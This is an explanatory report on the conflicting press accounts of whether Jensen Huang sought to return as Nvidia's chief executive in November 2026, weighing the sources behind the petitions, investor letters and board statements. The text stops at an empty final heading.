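# Did Jensen Huang seek a return to Nvidia? The conflicting reports of November 2026

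## How Huang lost the job, and who could give it back

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, and led it from 1993 until November 2026. The company announced his resignation on November 12, and its board gave him the job back eleven days later. Press reports from the days in between conflict. Some described Huang as exploring a comeback, while others treated his return as finished, and much of the information came from anonymous sources.

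Huang started Nvidia with Curtis Priem and Chris Malachowsky. Its early successes were graphics chips for computer games. Later its CUDA software let programmers use the same processors for general computing, and eventually for AI. By November 2026 Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion, and its chips trained AI models and powered services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Nvidia is preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang, WSJ reports* (2026). *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* (Bell, 2026) pointed out that Huang had been chief executive since the founding, so the company had never had to replace its chief executive. In January Huang had said, "There will never be one like me." *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, recalled the remark after the directors had begun to investigate him.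 At that point the board had no chair and the company had no head of compliance.

### November 8 to 12

The trouble became public on Sunday, November 8. In NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, an email to employees that the company also posted online, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and took full responsibility, without naming anyone else. He also wrote that he was "fully committed to NVIDIA" and would work to regain his colleagues' confidence. ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026) includes a company comment that addressed his job more directly, saying Huang "is committed to continuing to lead NVIDIA."

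The board opened an investigation the same day. In Nvidia's announcement, it said it was responding to recent reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. A committee of independent directors, who are not part of the company's management, would oversee the work with outside lawyers and examine all available information. The board added that it had no reason to think anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, that Huang had promised to cooperate, and that it had confidence in him. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation.

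The investigation stemmed from suspicion about a businesswoman who had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and a large Nvidia customer. US officials told the New York Times that the Chinese government had recruited her and that she had passed information to Beijing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026), a summary of coverage from several outlets, also includes Newsweek's caution that nobody had proved she was a spy or had given China any advantage. The Chinese government called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing."

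On Wednesday, November 11, the New York Times, citing five people who had worked at Nvidia, reported that Huang had also had a relationship with a vice-president who reported directly to him. Reached by phone, Huang told the reporter not to talk to him directly and hung up without confirming or denying the relationship. Within hours, just before 6 p.m. according to Talking Points Memo's *WSJ Says NVIDA Prepping to Boot Jensen Huang*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to oust him over the two relationships. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter and said the directors might meet that day. Nvidia's shares fell about 8% in after-hours trading.

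The directors did meet late that night, a source told Reuters. Stanciuc (2026) reported this the next morning in *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting*, adding that the company had announced no decision. That was accurate, but the headline was probably already out of date, because a company filing dates the board's acceptance of Huang's resignation to November 11, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

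On Thursday, November 12, NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The company thanked him for "immeasurable contributions" and gave no reason for his departure. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

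### Resigned or pushed out

The board did not explain Huang's departure until five days later, on November 17, when Jones said at the start of a call with financial analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily "after disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". He would not take questions about the circumstances, Hanson (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. Writing for the Associated Press, Condon and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*, did not describe the departure as voluntary and called it a "stunning ouster".

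The two descriptions can both be true. Huang's exit was "voluntary" in the sense that he handed in a resignation and the directors accepted it, so they never had to vote him out. The Journal reported what the directors were preparing to do if he stayed. Executives who learn that a board has the votes to dismiss them often resign first, and the timing here fits that pattern well. The report of a planned firing came in the early evening, the board met that night, and the accepted resignation bore that day's date. This is still an inference, because nobody has said on the record who raised the idea of resigning, or whether the directors had told Huang what would happen otherwise. And since he resigned, the firing never took place, so no later event could confirm that part of the Journal's story outright.

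The difference matters for the question of a comeback, since an executive who leaves because he has had enough must change his mind before he wants to return. Three days before the board accepted his resignation, Huang was telling employees that he meant to stay and win back their trust, and nothing he is known to have said that week suggests that he was tired of the job. He very likely wanted it back, but that doesn't show that he tried to get it.

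The investigation that the board opened on November 8 concerned foreign intelligence, but Jones said Huang resigned over personal conduct. Kim's inquiry was only a few days old when Huang left, and Jones still described it as ongoing on November 17. So Huang did not lose his post because of anything investigators had found, and the directors' judgment, rather than any finding, stood in the way of his return.

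### Who decides

Huang did not hold the special shares that let some founders of large technology companies outvote all other shareholders. Stanciuc reported that he owned about 3.6% of Nvidia and that the company's bylaws let a majority of its 11 directors dismiss the chief executive with or without cause. Every director apart from Huang counted as independent. Once he gave up his seat along with his job, he had no vote on the board.

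Huang's return therefore needed the consent of the remaining directors, with Jones as chair. Supporters, investors and politicians could lobby the board, but none of them could appoint a chief executive. NVIDIA announced on November 23 that the board had voted unanimously to bring Huang back.

Huang had dozens of direct reports and, by several accounts, no designated successor. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, warned on November 11 that removing him at once could be hard on Nvidia for that reason (*Nvidia board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after extramarital affairs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the board was already working with an outside firm to identify candidates. Kress's appointment gave the board time to find a permanent chief executive. The board announced a search and said it would consider people from inside and outside the company. That wording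 did not rule Huang out, but the directors had accepted his resignation the night before, so it was hardly an invitation to return.

### Four things that "sought a return" can mean

On November 17 Huang wrote in a public post that he would be honored to return if the board decided that his return was in the best interest of the company and the country. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) described the post as a signal of interest, Condon and Chan called it an offer, and a summary line on Hanson's article called it a bid. Each description suggests a different answer to whether Huang "sought" a return, so it helps to set out what seeking a return could mean.

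At its weakest, "exploring" a return means that Huang talked about coming back in private, with friends, advisers or directors. People who have just lost a job after 33 years will talk about it, and such a conversation commits nobody to anything. Approaching a director directly would be a much more serious step than complaining to a friend, yet a newspaper might describe either as "exploring".

Seeking a return can also mean letting other people campaign for him. A campaign leaves public traces such as open letters, signatures and interviews, so it is usually clear that one happened, but Huang's part in it is in doubt. He might have asked for it, known about it and kept quiet, or learned of it from the news. His silence is weak evidence, because someone under investigation by his former employer has good reasons to say nothing, whether or not he wants to return.

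A third possibility is that Huang said publicly that he would accept the job. This is the easiest to establish because anyone can read the statement, though it still needs careful reading. "I would return if the board asked" leaves it to the directors to act first. But it also lets them and the public know that he would accept, which puts pressure on the board even if the sentence is polite.

In the strictest sense, Huang sought a return only if he kept pressing for the job after the board refused. Before a refusal, a former chief executive who makes himself available may just be answering his supporters. If he keeps lobbying directors who have told him they do not intend to reinstate him, there is little doubt that he is seeking a return. But he could do this entirely in private, so it may be among the hardest ways of seeking a return to document.

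Any of these could have happened without the others, so a report that establishes one does not establish the rest. Huang could have made a public offer without ever encouraging a campaign, for example, or talked privately for a week and then dropped the idea.

### Where a report gets its information

Most people who followed the story learned of the Wall Street Journal's November 11 article through other outlets. The Journal's article was an original report, meaning one that rests on the outlet's own sources or documents. Reuters then published a secondary report, which retold the Journal's findings, credited the Journal and warned that Reuters "could not immediately verify the reports." Newspapers in Singapore and Seoul printed the Reuters story. By the end of the evening at least four news organisations had published the claim, but it still rested on what the Journal's informants had said.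 Judging a claim's reliability requires counting the separate sources behind it rather than the outlets that carry it.

Reuters repeated the Journal's report of the planned firing but had its own source for the board meeting that night. This partly supports the Journal, because we would expect a meeting about Huang's future if the Journal was right, but it does not establish that the directors meant to fire him.

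Reports also tend to become more specific as they are retold. Huang's email of November 8 admits infidelity and, in a separate paragraph, mentions national security concerns "raised in news reports". It doesn't connect the two or identify a woman. By the next morning, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia investigates after CEO admits affair linked to spy reports*, reported that Huang had admitted a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Condon and Chan later wrote that he had admitted to more than one affair, including one with the businesswoman. The email contains no such admission, though the newspapers may have described the relationship correctly. A writer who knows what other papers have alleged can easily read it into a vague confession, and could make the same mistake with a vague statement about a comeback.

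Unnamed sources are people whose identity the reporter knows but keeps from the reader. The usual label, "familiar with the matter", could fit a director, a lawyer, an assistant or a friend who had dinner with one of them. If the outlet is careful, citing such a source establishes that a person with some access told a reporter this and that an editor thought it solid enough to print. The evidence is stronger when the outlet gives the sources' number and positions. The Times's five people who had worked at Nvidia are worth more than an unspecified group of "people", although five colleagues can also repeat a single rumour. Later events help most. The Journal's sources said on Wednesday evening that Huang was on his way out, and by Thursday he had lost the job.

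The reader cannot judge why the source talked. A friend of Huang's might want to find out who would welcome a comeback, and a director might want to prevent one. The reader also cannot tell how much the source knew, which is the greater difficulty when a report is about intentions. The friend may have heard Huang speak of returning without knowing what the directors thought, while the director may know only that the board had no plan to take him back. Each could speak honestly to a different newspaper on the same day, and the two headlines would contradict each other.

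## The allies' campaign and the first report of a comeback, November 13 to 16

Huang's supporters began campaigning publicly within a day of his resignation. Between Friday, November 13 and Monday, November 16, Nvidia employees, two fund managers, Elon Musk and the organisers of a fast-growing petition pressed the board to take him back, or at least to keep his return possible. On Sunday, November 15, the Financial Times reported that Huang was also considering a return. That report relied on unnamed sources, so it is harder to verify than the public campaign.

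### Inside Nvidia

Some employees had supported Huang before he resigned. A longtime engineer used Nvidia's internal "suggestion box" to urge the board to consider employees' feelings before it acted, share what the investigation found, and formally ask the staff about "Jensen's continuing as our CEO." Wired, which had reviewed internal correspondence, reported on November 13 that the post had attracted more than 1,600 comments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) reproduces much of that article.

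Wired wrote that "several" of the 1,600 comments asked the directors to find a way to bring Huang back, so the total is not a count of his supporters. But at least two of his defenders were anonymous and had nothing to gain by flattering a boss who might return. One wrote that everyone makes mistakes and that Huang needed a second chance.

Others supported Huang under their own names. One employee emailed the whole company to demand an explanation of his exit and wrote, "I stand by Jensen." About two dozen posted in his support on LinkedIn in the hours after the announcement, while Wired could not find a post from any employee who welcomed the resignation. This contrast is limited evidence of what employees thought, because anyone who wrote publicly that Huang should stay away would be in an awkward position if he came back. His supporters risked much less, since the interim chief executive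 had worked beside him for 13 years.

Some employees opposed Huang's return. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, published on November 15, noted in its headline that "not all Nvidians" wanted him back. After the reinstatement, Landymore (2026), in *Nvidia Employees Disgusted by Decision to Rehire*, collected more employee remarks from Wired and Yahoo Finance. Some had been written on an internal platform before the outcome was known. One employee doubted whether they would be comfortable at a company that did not take such affairs "extremely seriously". Another wrote that if Huang came back, "I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again." Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader, set out both sides on LinkedIn and concluded, "I don't have a clear answer." After the board's decision, an anonymous engineer told Yahoo Finance that this was "the worst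 outcome", because Nvidia had already suffered the harm of losing Huang and its staff would still be "working for a jerk".

Wired found it hard to tell how many employees felt this way, and Landymore added that Nvidia's "one team" culture leaves little room for criticising the founder. A formal staff survey, which the suggestion-box engineer had asked for, would have measured this better than any count of posts.

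The most direct pressure from inside Nvidia came in a letter to the board and top management, which The Wall Street Journal reported by late Monday, American time. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* (2026), a syndicated copy, adds that the letter also went to Huang's roughly 60 direct reports and describes it as an escalation of an internal push to reinstate him. Kommersant's *Директор Nvidia Халил* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's story, identifies the writer as Nader Khalil, a director who works on technology for developers. Khalil argued that Huang was uniquely qualified, that his relationships around the world were a strategic advantage for Nvidia, and that the United States needed his leadership to keep its dominance in AI. He warned that the company could lose people it could not replace if the board refused to bring Huang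 back.

Khalil put his name to the warning and sent it to the people who could fire him, so he probably meant it, but he may have been wrong. Borja (2026), in *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated*, quotes him as writing that "talent at Nvidia is now contemplating departing", which means that employees were considering leaving, not that they had decided to. At least one engineer had already left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*. That engineer objected to the board's silence, which the directors could have ended without rehiring anybody. But few people change jobs within four days, so we can infer little from the small number of departures about how many would have followed if the board had appointed someone else.

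### The open letter

The "Stand with Jensen" petition began circulating on social media on Friday, November 13. TechSpot's *Nearly 150,000 people sign petition requesting Jensen Huang back as Nvidia CEO* (2026) lists the organisers' three demands: the board should reinstate Huang while the investigation continued, give him a fair hearing, and explain publicly why he had left. The organisers argued that Huang "may have been forced out without due process" (CBS News, *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, 2026) and without even a few days to make his case.

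The complaint about speed has some force, because Huang left four days after the board opened its inquiry. The organisers' remedy, his immediate return, is harder to defend. A fair hearing doesn't require the person under investigation to keep running the company, and boards often put an executive on leave until they know more. Signers who only wanted the board to slow down were also endorsing Huang's immediate return.

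The signers included Musk, Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, and Garry Tan of the startup investor Y Combinator. TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* adds Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. Musk's support is the best documented. He wrote on X that he had signed a petition, although Tom's Hardware cautioned that it was unclear which one. TechPowerUp's *Jensen Huang Eyes NVIDIA Comeback* took it to be this one. Musk also predicted that Nvidia would lose critical deals without its founder, according to *Investors urge board to consider return of Jensen Huang* (2026), a Mint story that ChinaTechNews reposted. His companies buy Nvidia chips in bulk, so he had a customer's interest in who ran Nvidia.

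For Sweeney, Tom's Hardware relied on the list of signers, which it said "ostensibly" included him. A day later, on the same site, Haslam (2026) called Musk and Sweeney two of Huang's "biggest cheerleaders" in *Jensen Huang could be plotting return as Nvidia CEO, report claims*. That may well be true of Sweeney, but a name on an unverified list is weak evidence for it.

Many of the prominent signers had a stake in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run without depending on a big technology company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Petition to Reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, describes a large faction of senior people from Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, and from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Huang had been a leading defender of open-source models in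 Washington, where critics say they lack guardrails and help China. Supporters argue that these models keep power out of a few companies' hands, and many supporters are also investors, who profit when startups can build on cheap models. These signers therefore had their own reasons to want Huang back, whether or not he wanted to return.

### Counting the signatures

News outlets reported the running total on the campaign's website at different times. Fathima Zahra H's *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return* (2026) gave an early count. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) repeated TechCrunch's figure for Saturday afternoon, and The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026) gave the exact number on the counter. Evertiq's *Open letter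 demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) included the campaign's figure for current Nvidia employees and warned that the signatures could not be verified.

| Date | Total signatures | Claimed current employees | Outlet or author |
|---|---|---|---|
| By November 14 | over 43,000 | not given | Fathima Zahra H |
| November 14, afternoon | over 115,000 | not given | Inquisitr |
| November 15 | 133,326 | not given | The New Indian Express |
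| November 15 | over 150,000 | over 7,500 | Evertiq |
| November 15 | over 156,000 | over 7,500 | TechPowerUp |
| November 16, morning | over 170,000 | almost 9,000 | CBS News |
| November 16 | 175,000 | not given | TechRadar |

By November 17 the letter had close to 200,000 names. It had gained about 41,000 between Saturday afternoon and Sunday's highest count, then took roughly two more days to gain as many again, so signing was already slowing. The employee figure kept climbing, reaching 10,000 by November 20 in the Hindustan Times headline *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026), which has "employees" in quotation marks.

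They had good reason to, because people who signed chose their own category and nobody outside the campaign checked the total or the categories. CBS News, however, opened its article by stating that thousands of Nvidia employees had signed, without attributing the claim to the campaign. Old numbers also stayed in circulation. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, put the count at "more than 115,000" by Monday, which was true but about 55,000 lower than the count CBS had found that morning.

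So the petition is weak evidence of how many employees supported Huang, but fairly good evidence that support was broad. Nvidia's workforce is in the tens of thousands, so 9,000 genuine employees would be a substantial share of it, and even half as many would be hard for a board to ignore. The internal comments and LinkedIn posts also suggest broad support, and they don't depend on the website's counter. We can't tell from the petition what share of the staff wanted Huang back, because it offered no way to sign against him.

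### Two investors ask for time

Also on Friday, Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, posted a letter to Nvidia's board on X. Gavin Baker, the managing partner of Atreides Management, also signed it. They urged the directors to follow a "slow, measured, and deliberate process" and not to rule out anyone as leader, including Huang.

In their letter, Gerstner and Baker asked the board only to avoid ruling out Huang's return, a more modest request than the petition's. The headline of EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open* (2026) describes this accurately. The Mint story covers the same letter under a subheading saying that two major investors "call for" Huang's return, which overstates their request.

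Whether or not Gerstner and Baker intended it, a slow search still helped Huang a great deal by keeping a comeback possible. The Financial Times had reported that week that Nvidia's board had approached Rene Haas, the chief executive of the British chip designer Arm, as a possible successor. If Haas or anyone else had signed a contract, there would have been no vacancy for Huang to return to.

The CNBC report reposted in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026) called the two firms major shareholders. Nvidia was Altimeter's largest disclosed holding, but together the firms had disclosed only about $2.13 billion of its stock as of June 30, roughly 0.05% of a company worth about $4 trillion. Huang's own stake was more than sixty times as large as theirs combined. The firms had too few votes to prevail on their own, so any influence they had came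 from their reputations and from the chance that bigger shareholders privately agreed with them.

### The Financial Times report

On Sunday, November 15, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Huang himself was considering a return and had discussed it with confidants. Reuters relayed the report the same day, and The Korea Times carried the Reuters version as *Jensen Huang discusses comeback as Nvidia CEO with allies, FT reports* (2026). One ally told the Financial Times that they were putting together a "war room" of Silicon Valley executives to lobby for Huang's return, that they would seek White House support, and that Huang supported the efforts. Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment outside business hours.

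More than one person supported the report that Huang had talked about returning, but the claims about the war room and Huang's approval of it came from a single ally who was helping to organise it.

If the sources were Huang's confidants, or friends they had confided in, they were well informed about what he had said and probably wanted him to succeed. An organiser recruiting for the war room had an even plainer reason to say that Huang supported the effort, because executives are more willing to lobby a board for someone who wants the job than for someone who might turn it down and embarrass them. A report in a respected newspaper that a comeback was under discussion could also make the directors hesitate before hiring Haas. The statement about Huang's support was therefore useful to the ally who made it, though that doesn't mean the ally was lying.

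Later events support the report. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘I own my mistakes’: Jensen Huang offers to return as Nvidia CEO* that two days later Huang said publicly he would come back if the board asked. It would be odd for him to make that offer on Tuesday if he had not been considering a return on Sunday. The offer is much weaker evidence for the ally's claim, because Huang could have wanted his job back without approving of a lobbying group.

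The ally also told the newspaper, "Everyone that matters in tech outside the frontier labs loves Jensen." The frontier labs are the companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them keep those models closed. The ally's exception for these labs fits MIT Technology Review's finding that many of the petition's signers had bet on open models. It also suggests that the ally was thinking about which parts of the industry could be recruited.

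The war room's purpose is much clearer than its actions. The Reuters version describes an organiser assembling a group and intending to approach the White House, but it identifies no members and mentions no meeting or phone call with a director. Landymore later wrote of President Trump's involvement in the board's decision to rehire Huang, but that doesn't show that the war room brought it about.

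### From "discussed" to "plotting"

The story spread quickly. BNN Bloomberg (2026) posted the Reuters version at 4:35 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, November 15, under the same headline as The Korea Times. The Korea Times published it when it was Monday morning in Seoul but still Sunday evening in New York, which explains part of the confusion over dates. TechPowerUp's article is dated Sunday, while Haslam's came out on Monday in both time zones. All of these articles cover the same report, so the different dates do not indicate a second round of reporting.

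TechPowerUp credits both the Financial Times and Reuters at the end of its article, but Reuters was again repeating another paper's story, so the Reuters credit adds no confirmation.

The wording of the reports changed more than the facts did. Reuters' headline said Huang was discussing a comeback with allies, which is close to what the sources could know. BNN Bloomberg's page title says he is "mulling" one, and AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang considering comeback as Nvidia CEO* (2026) says he is considering it. Both are fair, since Reuters' first sentence also says he was considering it. TechPowerUp's "eyes" is a little stronger because it implies that he wanted the job. A person may discuss a return with friends because he hasn't decided whether he wants one. TechPowerUp's article is more careful than its headline and begins by saying that Huang had "talked with close confidants".

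Haslam's "could be plotting" is the least faithful of them. In the Financial Times' account, the ally was making the plans, but the headline attributes them to Huang and implies that they were secret. Adding "could be" doesn't fix this, because the sources had not described Huang as plotting at all. TechRadar covered the same report on the same day and wrote, more accurately, that Huang "may be considering the possibility" of a return.

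As outlets repeated the story, they also described the war room as further along than the ally had. The ally had told a newspaper about putting it together. Within a day, AsiaOne wrote in a subheading that the allies "form" it, TechPowerUp wrote that they "have now set up" the group, and Haslam wrote in a headline that they "have formed" it. TechPowerUp added that the group's purpose was to lobby the board. This was a sensible guess, because nobody else could reinstate Huang, but the Reuters version mentions only lobbying for his return.

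### How much was Huang's doing?

No account from those four days describes Huang directing the campaign, whether by drafting the open letter, recruiting an executive or asking an investor to write to the board. The people who did these things had their own reasons. Employees were worried about the company, Gerstner and Baker had money in the stock, the open-source investors stood to lose an ally in Washington, and Musk needed chips. The first employee appeal came before the resignation, when there was no comeback to organise. A similar campaign would probably have formed without Huang's involvement, so its existence is very weak evidence of what he wanted.

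The evidence that Huang approved is the ally's remark to the Financial Times, which covers only the war room. The phrase "had Huang's support" is also vague. Huang might have asked for the effort, agreed when a friend proposed it, or merely thanked someone who told him about it. An ally could honestly describe any of these as support, but the campaign would be Huang's own only if he had asked for it.

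TechSpot noted that the petition's organisers said their campaign was not endorsed by Nvidia or by Huang. This need not contradict the ally's account, because the petition and the war room may have been separate projects run by different people. That possibility was easy to miss in articles that mentioned both in consecutive paragraphs. The disclaimer also doesn't prove that Huang kept his distance. The organisers had an obvious legal reason to publish one, since they were using his name and his former company's, and it could be true even if he privately welcomed the campaign.

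No source reports that Huang saw the petition, but by Saturday it had more than 115,000 names and coverage in the national press, and it concerned his own job. It is very hard to believe that he didn't know about it. He could have asked the organisers to stop, and there is no sign that he did. But the investigation gave him a reason to keep quiet, as did his agreement to testify before Congress, which TechCrunch reported and Inquisitr repeated.

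## Huang's public offer and the board's refusal, November 15 to 17

On the morning of Tuesday, November 17, Huang said publicly for the first time that he would take his old job back. Late that afternoon, Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board did not intend to give it to him. People in Washington and around the company had already argued for two days over his possible return. The Treasury secretary wanted an outsider to run Nvidia, the president said he would not mind having Huang back, and three unnamed people told Reuters that the directors were not considering it.

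### Bessent and Trump disagree

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox News on Sunday morning, November 15, that Nvidia's board should look outside the company for its next chief executive. He accused Nvidia of a "culture of noncompliance" with US rules that bar sales of its most advanced chips to China. Berkowitz (2026), in *Bessent questions did Nvidia "goose" earnings with suspect China chip sales*, quotes him asking whether Nvidia had pressed "seemingly illicit sales to goose their revenues and their earnings". Bessent wanted answers from the board and its outside lawyers within ten days. Nvidia did not immediately comment.

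Bessent insisted that it didn't matter whether the businesswoman was really a spy, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank* (Ma, 2026). If a bank had complied this badly, he said, regulators would already be inside it and "a lot of the executives would be removed". His call for an outsider would have excluded not only Huang but also Kress and Ian Buck, a top Nvidia engineer, both of whom Ma listed as possible successors.

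He was accusing Nvidia while the investigations were still going on, and he had a quarrel of his own. Two days earlier he had told CNBC that the Treasury and three other departments had wanted Megaspeed on the trade blacklist for months, "But Commerce has the pen." When Fox asked why Megaspeed had stayed off the list, he turned to Nvidia's conduct. On Monday the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that they also said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. That is some evidence against a general culture of noncompliance at Nvidia, but it doesn't show whether the company's earlier sales were compliant.

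In the remarks that Berkowitz and Ma quote, Bessent was discussing the search for a successor and did not directly address a comeback. He called Huang an "incredible innovator", but he wanted a "dramatic shakeup" because of sales made under Huang, so he probably did not have Huang in mind for the job. *Bessent calls for Nvidia leadership shake-up amid China chip scandal* (Bacall, 2026) reported the interview as a call for an outside candidate, which is how most viewers would have understood it. *Scott Bessent has changed his tune on Nvidia leadership* (Pringle, 2026) reported that a week later Bessent described Huang as "on the outside now", which allowed Huang to count as an outside candidate.

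According to Hanson, Trump wrote on the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace him. By Monday, November 16, Trump had changed his mind. He told reporters that he would "certainly not mind seeing" Huang reinstated (CNA's *Trump says 'would not mind' Huang being reinstated at Nvidia* (2026)), and added that Huang had "learned a big lesson".

Trump also said he did not believe that his relationship with Huang had put national security at risk, according to Reuters' *Trump backs potential return of Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He doubted that the businesswoman was a spy but promised to look into it. He reasoned that people say this about any beautiful woman from China, according to Political Wire's *Trump Open to Reinstatement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which drew on the New York Times. This guess about why people make such accusations is not evidence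 about her case. Two unnamed sources told Reuters the same day that the evidence so far suggested she had probably shared information with Chinese intelligence but was not a fully trained spy.

Condon and Chan called the disagreement between Trump and Bessent a "surprising split" in the administration. The two men wanted different outcomes, but both could have been right about the facts, because Trump was talking about Huang's personal conduct and whether the woman was a spy, while Bessent was talking about where Nvidia's chips had gone.

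Trump's support was also milder than some of the coverage suggested. He said that he "would not mind" Huang's reinstatement, and ABC News' *Trump says he 'would not mind' if Jensen Huang is reinstated* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* (2026) used that phrase in their headlines. Reuters wrote that he "backs" a potential return, and a summary above the Reuters story in The Korea Times reported him as saying that he would welcome one. The Straits Times later wrote that he had "endorsed the comeback bid", although Huang had made no public bid when Trump spoke. *Nvidia's board reportedly 'not considering reinstating Jensen Huang'* (Allan, 2026) quoted Trump as saying that a return "certainly isn't a bad idea", which none of these other outlets quoted.

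Trump's and Bessent's opinions both mattered to the board. The government decides which chips Nvidia may export, and several agencies were examining its business, so directors thinking of rehiring Huang would have had to consider how Washington would react. Trump's opinion eased that worry, while Bessent's added to it. One of Huang's allies had told the Financial Times on Sunday that the war room would seek White House support. Trump's remark the next day may have resulted from that effort, but he was already Huang's friend and spoke with him often, so he didn't need to be lobbied to speak well of him.

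### Three people on the board's position

On Monday evening, New York time, Reuters reported that the campaign had not persuaded the directors. *Nvidia rules out Huang comeback as campaign for his return grows* (2026), the Reuters story as republished by Singapore's Business Times, attributes this to three people, one of whom told Reuters, "The Nvidia board is not considering bringing Jensen back."

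Reuters cited three people, which is stronger sourcing than the single ally who had described the war room, but it identified them only as familiar with the matter. A source on the board might have been tired of the petition and hoped to discourage it. One involved in the search might have wanted to reassure outside candidates, since few executives would leave a good job for one that the founder could reclaim within the year. Neither motive makes the statement false, and the chairman said much the same thing under his own name the next day.

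The report did not contradict the Financial Times' story of the day before, which concerned Huang's thinking and not the directors'.

"Not considering" describes only the board's position at the time. The directors might have debated a comeback and rejected it, or they might have been busy with an investigation and never put the subject on the agenda. The Business Times' headline used "rules out", which implies that they had made a decision. Allan stayed closer to the source by quoting the original words and adding "reportedly". On Tuesday morning, the Wall Street Journal also wrote that the board was not considering reinstatement, in Whelan (2026), *Jensen Huang Breaks Silence, Signals Willingness to Return as Nvidia CEO*. That report adds weight if the Journal had its own sources, but little if the same three people talked to both publications.

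Reuters also reported warnings from governance experts and some investors that bringing Huang back before the investigations were complete could expose Nvidia to new risks. This objection would be much weaker if the investigators cleared him.

### What Huang wrote

Huang posted his statement on X on Tuesday morning. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang breaks his silence after resigning as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reproduces it. He thanked his supporters and apologised, writing that he had "made serious mistakes" in his personal life and "did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA". In his email of November 8, he had admitted being unfaithful to his wife. He now also admitted falling short as an employee, and said he deeply regretted the problems he had created for the board.

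Huang's apology was a considerable concession. The petition's organisers had argued that Nvidia pushed him out without due process, but Huang did not complain about the speed of his exit or the directors' fairness. By accepting that he had fallen below the company's standards, he came close to agreeing that they had a good reason to let him go. The apology was also good tactics, because directors can more easily rehire a man who has apologised to them than one who has accused them of treating him unjustly.

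Huang promised to cooperate with the board's investigation, recalled that he had come to the United States 53 years earlier, and wrote, "I love our country, and I love NVIDIA." The patriotic passage reads like an indirect reply to the spying allegations. He did not write about Megaspeed, export rules or the businesswoman. That was prudent, because he had agreed to answer questions from congressional committees in two weeks and anything he wrote could come up there. But it meant his apology covered his personal conduct and did not answer Bessent's complaint about Nvidia's sales.

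Huang then said he had seen "an outpouring of calls" for his return from employees, investors, business partners and customers, and that many people continued to contact him directly. The public evidence only partly supports this. Many employees had certainly asked for him back, and Musk was a customer and a supporter. But the best-known investors, Gerstner and Baker, had only urged Nvidia not to rush to replace him before all the facts were known. Outsiders cannot check the private messages, and Huang had an obvious interest in making the demand sound broad.

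Huang then wrote that he "would be honored to answer these calls and return as CEO" if the board decided that his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company "and America".

The condition required very little of the board, though it sounds demanding. Directors are supposed to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders when they choose a chief executive, so they would have to believe most of this before appointing anybody. Its main effect was to acknowledge that the choice was theirs. The word "America" is unusual and suggests that Huang had the national security debate in mind. By promising to "answer these calls", he also presented his return as something other people wanted and he would agree to.

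Huang did not offer to wait until the investigation had cleared him, a condition the board might have liked to see. The petition demanded that Nvidia reinstate him while the inquiry continued, and he neither repeated that demand nor distanced himself from it. The directors could have accepted his offer that afternoon or after Kim had finished his work.

### How far the post settles the question

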